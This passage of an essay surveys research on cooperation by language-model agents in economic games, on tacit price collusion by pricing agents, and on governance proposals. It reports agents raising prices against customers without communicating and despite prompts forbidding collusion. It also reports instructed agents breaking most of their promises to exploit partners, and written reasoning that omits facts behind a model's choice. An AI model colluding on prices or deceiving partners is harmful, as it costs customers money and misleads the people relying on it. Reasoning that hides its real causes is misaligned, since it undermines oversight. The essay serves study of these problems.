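DeepSeekMath is the best evidence for the third account. It almost stopped contributing after a further stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But two thirds of the drop in its contributions happened during fine-tuning, before the model received any rewards. Contributions from SmolLM2 and Tülu-3 also fell sharply during fine-tuning. The high starting figures may not mean much, because SmolLM2's base model contributed almost every time regardless of the return and could just have been favouring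 one of the answers.

Liu, Du and colleagues found little sign of maximising in a separate test. They gave the models made-up records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. Keeping the tokens always earns more in a last round. Yet averaged over all families and stages, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in a last round and 73.2% otherwise. Most of these models are small, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

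Reasoning models also sometimes refuse to cooperate when they would lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had to share information and lost nothing by doing so, but some treated the exchange as a negotiation. OpenAI's o3 argued clearly for withholding help in 39.3% of its private notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, did so in none of its notes. A selfish agent has no reason to withhold help in this situation, so o3 seems to have applied bargaining ideas where they didn't belong. It could have learned those ideas from text or from training that rewarded winning.

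### What written reasoning can show

A model's written reasoning shows which arguments it produced and sometimes reveals a mistake, such as Llama's about the pot, but it is weaker evidence of why the model made its choice. When o1-mini cites Nash equilibrium, the theory may have led it to defect, or the model may be using textbook language to describe a calculation it would have made anyway. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges that models may rationalise their choices.

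A model's written reasoning can also leave out facts that affected its choice. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) varied facts about the other party and checked whether models mentioned them. One model's choices clearly changed in response to one of these facts, but its reasoning did not clearly cite it. Outsiders usually see only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, and the summaries revealed even less.

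Changing how a model reasons gives better evidence of whether reasoning affects cooperation than reading its reasoning does. In *The Memory Curse*, researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning from a public goods game that dwelt on long-term consequences. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a trust game that was not in the training. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate directly. Even so, it kept reasoning and cooperated more, which shows that the content of the reasoning matters as well as the amount.

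### An experiment to separate the accounts

De Melo and colleagues recommend isolating the effect of reasoning during play by switching it on and off in a single model, with several levels of effort. That would show whether reasoning lowers cooperation, but not which account explains why. A full test would start with two copies of a model, one pretrained on ordinary text and one on the same text with the game theory and economics removed. Researchers would then make two versions of each copy, both with the same basic assistant training but only one with added reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Every version would play with reasoning on and off. The accounts predict different changes in cooperation, compared with the ordinary-text copy that has had no such reinforcement learning and plays with reasoning off.

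| Account | Mathematics training, reasoning off | No mathematics training, reasoning on | Same, with game theory removed from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning exposes self-interest | No fall | Fall | Fall |
| Reasoning retrieves textbook arguments | No fall | Fall, mainly in games that look like exercises | No fall |
| Training teaches maximising | Fall | No fall | No fall |

More than one explanation could be true, and the falls in cooperation would then add up. The games should include a trustee's decision or a dictator's gift, where expectations about the other player hardly matter, and the prompt should set no goal. The versions without mathematics training should get the same amount of another kind of reinforcement learning, because rewards can also raise cooperation. In *Coopshift*, cooperation rose after a later training stage that rewarded Nemotron-Cascade for following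 instructions.

An easier first step would be to compare the reasoning and instruction-following branches of Olmo 3. Liu, Du and colleagues tested only the instruction-following branch. Giving both branches the same dilemma, once as a payoff table and once as an ordinary story, would test the third account and provide some evidence about the second.

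## What self-interested play does to groups of agents

Whether an agent gains by defecting depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a large population of agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs, with the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). Some always defect, and the rest play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The table shows the left-hand player's total payoff over ten rounds.

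| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 |

If a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat, the average scores are

tit-for-tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*

constant defection: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*

Tit-for-tat does better when 17*x* is more than 1, so it needs only about 6% of the population (one in seventeen). Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues call this share the invasion barrier in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. If strategies that earn more become more common, tit-for-tat spreads if it starts above the barrier and dies out if it starts below it. In a small population, chance can raise its share above the barrier. They also show that when payoffs only weakly affect how strategies spread, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors is more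 likely to take over than a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage, provided the barrier is below one third and the population is big enough. With these numbers, a population of four is big enough.

### Last-round defection

The calculation assumes random pairing, no mistakes, only two strategies, a population in which higher earners multiply, and no agents that exploit the last round. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit-for-tat and 28 against its own kind, while tit-for-tat would earn 30 and 27 against the same opponents. Both earn 9 against a constant defector. Last-round defectors therefore displace tit-for-tat. Once they are common, defecting from round nine earns 30 against them instead of 28, so defection starts earlier and earlier until everybody defects from round one and ends with 10. The population reaches the same result as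 backward induction by trial and error, without any agent having to reason it out.

Players who refuse to defect first can stop defection from moving to earlier rounds. A player who first defects in round nine instead of round ten scores 2 points more against a last-round defector but 2 points fewer against someone who sticks to tit-for-tat, so defecting earlier raises a player's average score only if last-round defectors outnumber those who stick to tit-for-tat.

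*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) described the evidence as inconclusive, after more than half a century of research, on whether people cooperate less as they gain experience. Most experiments are too short to settle the question. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues brought the same people back on 20 weekdays, and 94 of them played up to 400 ten-round games each. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stabilized. Almost 40% of the players never made a habit of defecting first, although this cost them money, and overall cooperation stayed above 84%. In a simulation, cooperation unravelled completely without such players but partly survived once they made up more than about 10% of the population.

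Populations of language models might contain both types. In Affonso's survey, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none. But the population model may not predict what language models do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) solved a model of this kind under 80 combinations of population size, error rate and selection strength. In all 80, constant defection became more common as the payoffs grew. The language models' pooled choices moved the other way, mainly because of the GPT and Grok models. Companies also choose models for price or coding ability, and hardly ever for prisoner's dilemma scores, so there is little reason to expect the best-scoring strategy to spread.

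### Two firms that set prices

In all these games, more cooperation is better because the players are the only ones affected. But when competing firms cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

Lu and colleagues tested their agents in a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Each product costs 1 to make, and in each round a firm sells

100 × e^(8 − 4 × own price) / (e^(8 − 4 × own price) + e^(8 − 4 × rival's price) + 1)

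The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge 1.47, which earns each about 22. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93 and earn about 34 from each.

This market contains a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms charge 1.93, each earns 34. If one then cuts its price to 1.65, its profit rises to about 41 and its rival's falls to 19. If both charge 1.65, each earns 29. Customers are better off when both firms "defect". At the monopoly price, about 27 of every 100 potential customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the Nash price.

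The game was repeated, so self-interest alone doesn't determine the price. If firms punish any price cut by charging 1.47 forever, the monopoly price is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor δ is above about 0.4.

Lu and colleagues ran untrained GPT-4o, the homo economicus copy and the homo moralis copy, mostly in matched pairs. The agents could not communicate, but they saw both firms' past prices and kept notes on their plans. One prompt favoured collusion by stressing long-run profit. The other favoured competition by encouraging the agents to explore and noting that undercutting a rival raises sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 of 300 rounds.

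| Agent (and its rival) | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (GPT-4o) | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Homo economicus (homo economicus) | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Homo moralis (homo moralis) | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| Homo economicus (homo moralis) | 1.656 | 1.483 |
| Homo moralis (homo economicus) | 1.683 | 1.490 |

Under the collusive prompt, GPT-4o went about four fifths of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, homo economicus a little over half of the way and homo moralis just over a third. So homo economicus, though trained to be selfish, charged customers less than GPT-4o, which nearly always repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. At these average prices, each GPT-4o firm would earn about 33 a round, each homo economicus firm 31 and each homo moralis firm 29, so a company that cares only about profit would pick GPT-4o without the extra training. Under the competitive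 prompt, homo economicus priced almost exactly at the Nash level on average, though its prices were widely scattered around it.

The utility function that homo moralis was trained on doesn't explain its low prices. Lu and colleagues consider them consistent with the agent's Kantian preferences, but the function leaves out customers and counts only the agent's own profit. When both firms charge the same price, their profits are highest at 1.93, so the Kantian term should pull prices up. With equal weight on the two terms, the formula above gives an equilibrium price of about 1.71 in a single round, well above the Nash price. The agent charged less than 1.71 under both prompts, and less than the Nash price under one of them.

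The experiment is also small, with at most three runs per condition. Changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's price by 0.31, more than the 0.20 gap between the most and least collusive agents under the collusive prompt.

### Collusion among different models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a similar market with four firms and four current models from different companies. All were the cheapest versions, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee asked the models for long-run profit and mentioned neither coordination nor undercutting. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from full collusion with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT-5 Nano.

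GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time in Affonso's games, but when it set prices, they drifted above the monopoly level, where so many customers left that the firms gained nothing from charging more. Its low cooperation rate might have suggested that it would undercut its rivals until prices reached the Nash level. A model that looks like homo economicus when it chooses between two labelled options may not behave like it when it has to find a good price without knowing the demand formula.

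Mixing the models did not reliably protect customers. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. In mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. A regulator that looked for the firm profiting most from collusion would therefore identify a firm that had followed the price increase instead of the one that had led it.

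The way a company sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied two firms with identical products, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Language models that were given the full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Models that were given only summaries of past results, and revised a spread of possible prices every 25 periods, drifted towards the competitive level when they played each other. The researchers conclude that an audit limited to the model and its prompt would miss part of the cause.

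They also tested ordinary pricing programs that learn by trial and error. One algorithm often kept prices high, but of the 21 pairings without it, 20 ended in the competitive region after ten million periods. These programs were not trained on economics texts, so an agent that settles at the Nash price has not necessarily learned to do so from theory.

Some evidence comes from real markets, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites Assad and others, who found that margins at German petrol stations in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one had.

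### Messages between agents

Where cooperation is desirable, the easiest way to get it may be to let agents talk. Madmoun and Lahlou had four agents play a stag hunt in which each gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. Otherwise, hare hunters get 3 points and stag hunters get nothing. They prompted each agent to maximise its own score. Such an agent does better on average by hunting stag if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will too. If the others choose independently, that requires each of them to be more than about 67% likely to hunt stag.

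Without messages, groups of four different models never hunted stag together. When each agent could first broadcast a single nonbinding word, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination, so the method works with at least one early reasoning model. The messages changed only what the agents expected of each other and did not require them to become less selfish. An agent that expects the others to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too, so it has no reason to break its word.

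In a social dilemma, an agent can gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting. Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents send messages in their ten-round public goods game with punishment. Contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They attribute the fall to the exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. If the percentages are shares of the tokens available, each agent must have spent about 18 tokens on punishment without messages and about 39 with them.

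When the researchers increased the multiplier from 1.6 to 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and earnings from 457.9 to 480 tokens. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, each contributed token returns one token to its giver, so contributing costs nothing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. The earnings are also hard to explain, since full contributions over ten rounds should have given each player 800 tokens before any punishment.

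Whether messages help in a dilemma depends partly on whether cooperators can single out a cheat. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave each copy of Google's Gemma 3 one of three characters. A neutral agent maximised its own payoff, a benevolent one avoided taking advantage of others, and a deceptive one misled them for its own benefit. The neutral agent is the closest to homo economicus.

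In a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, the experimenters reversed 10% of moves at random. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. In one game without messages, two neutral agents kept retaliating out of step and ended in unbroken defection. With messages, an agent could explain a defection and announce that it would cooperate next. After both had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without, and they broke only about 1% of their promises. Deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs, but their partners could respond by defecting only against them. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average scores into a population model like the one above, the deceptive type died out if agents could send messages.

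The result reversed in a four-player game about a shared resource, where everyone benefits from the agents who do the cleaning and nobody can exclude a free-rider. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them, while its partners' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. A neutral agent in the same position saw its earnings fall from 4.03 to 1.50 when messages were allowed. Messages therefore helped the group against a merely self-interested agent but made it vulnerable to one that lied. All of these results come from one model with 12 billion parameters, and the deceptive agents had been instructed to deceive.

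### Training against varied partners

Developers can also change the partners that agents meet in training. Piche and colleagues found that language models rewarded for their own points became greedy when trained against copies of themselves. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues kept the selfish reward but varied the partners. Instead of language models, they used small networks that learned only from games. The networks played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they faced.

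These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, and so did agents that were told who their partner was.

Weis and colleagues found that varied partners force an agent to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. But an adaptable agent is open to extortion, because a partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. New agents trained against an adaptable one learned to extort it. When two extortionists met, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both gradually did.

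This process gave the agents no concern for each other. The result shows that self-interest and skill can produce cooperation when agents are uncertain about their partners, and that removing the uncertainty can destroy that cooperation. Language models already adapt to their prompts, so the method may carry over to them, but Weis and colleagues did not test this. Training pricing agents in the same way could also teach them to collude.

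### Choosing an agent's aims or its rules

Chen, Hansen and Lu propose in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that developers choose an agent's aims explicitly. A developer would write down a utility function, which states how much the agent should value things such as its own payoff and equality. The developer would then use the function to generate training examples, as Lu and colleagues did for their two copies of GPT-4o. Independent evaluators would have the agent play many versions of standard games and estimate which utility function best fits its choices.

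The evaluators would certify an agent for a particular model version, prompt, tools and type of work, and would have to test it again if any of these changed. If a certified agent caused harm, courts would presume that its developer had not been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. Regulators could set different standards for different jobs, such as competitive prices for pricing agents and good conduct in trust games for agents that manage other people's money.

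The main attraction is that outsiders could see and dispute the numbers. At present, an agent's concern for other players is a by-product of training for other purposes, and nobody has to say how large it should be. Chen and colleagues also expect the tests to be hard to cheat, because evaluators can keep varying the payoffs and detect an agent that plays "fairly" regardless of them.

The duopoly experiment, however, exposes a weakness in relying on estimated utility functions. Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that trained preferences affect markets, and write that the homo economicus agent "settles at monopoly pricing", but the published averages put it only a little over halfway there. The homo moralis agent resisted collusion although its utility function favoured higher prices. A regulator who had read only the two functions would have wrongly predicted which agent was better for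 customers. Chen and colleagues also want evaluators to test agents in simulated markets, and those tests look more useful than the estimated function.

The alternative is an agent that pursues the interests of its principal, the person or company it acts for, within rules that protect everybody else. An agent that dislikes being ahead may give away its principal's money, as GPT-4o would when it offers an equal split to someone who would have accepted less. Concern for "the other player" can also favor the wrong party, since in a duopoly that player is the rival firm. Competition law can protect customers without requiring every developer to decide how much an agent should care about them, and governments can change the law in public. Weis and colleagues' results also suggest that agents with selfish aims may still learn to cooperate when cooperation benefits them.

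This approach works only if the rules cover the harm. As Lee notes, a violation of competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, but the pricing agents reached high prices without communicating. Telling agents to obey the rules may not be enough either. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

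For pricing, enforcement looks more promising than a utility function that includes concern for others, because prices are visible and the victims aren't players in the game. The case for building in such concern is stronger where nobody is watching, as with the coffee box or a trustee whose client can't check the accounts. The two approaches are compatible, and an evaluator could use the games that Chen and colleagues recommend to check whether an agent keeps to its rules when it would gain by breaking them.

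### From agents' play back to training text

Barnesian performativity could build up over generations of models. Agents trained on game theory would defect more often, people who dealt with them would become less cooperative, and what those people wrote would become training text for the next models. This requires every step to happen and to push behaviour towards homo economicus.

The evidence that game theory affects how agents play comes from fine-tuning on solved games and from lessons in prompts, not from textbooks. There is better evidence that people respond to how others play. One participant in the experiment by Mao and colleagues tried to cooperate at first, but saw the daily bonus shrink as partners defected in the final rounds. The participant then "inevitably began defecting first", initially in round ten and eventually in round eight. Those partners were people, but software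 can affect its rivals too. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology.

It is much less clear that such changes last or spread to the rest of people's lives. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, cooperation was higher at the start of each day than at the end of the day before, by about 17 percentage points in round nine and 14 in round ten. A night away from the game evidently reversed some of the decline. None of these studies tested whether people who deal with selfish agents become more selfish towards their friends or colleagues.

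The third link, from changed behaviour to changed text, has the least evidence. Records of how agents play are already online, including in research papers. But nobody seems to have measured whether dealing with agents changes what people write about trust or self-interest, or how much of that writing reaches a training set.

There is better evidence for the last link, that ordinary writing about AI systems can influence later ones. When Tice and colleagues removed most text about AI from pretraining, the model chose the bad option less often. Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment resembles a small version of the whole loop, without the people or the training. They put lessons from earlier games into prompts, which lowered earnings in later games. But part of that loss came from punishment, which homo economicus would not have used.

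Even if all the links hold, the loop might fade away. Suppose agents play the two-player stag hunt described earlier, where hunting stag is the better choice if the chance that the partner does so is above 75%. Their estimates of that chance vary around an average of 80%. Game theory text lowers the average by 3 points, a few more agents hunt hare, and records of their games lower the next generation's average by half as much again, or 1.5 points. If every later fall is half the size of the one before, the total approaches

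3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.5) = 6 points

The average ends at about 74%, just below the threshold, so most agents hunt hare. The text alone would have left it at 77%. If each fall were a fifth of the one before, the average would fall by 3.75 points in total and most agents would keep hunting stag. Nobody has estimated the real fraction. It could be negative, because people who read that agents defect may respond with better contracts, message channels and penalties that make cooperation safer for the next generation of agents.
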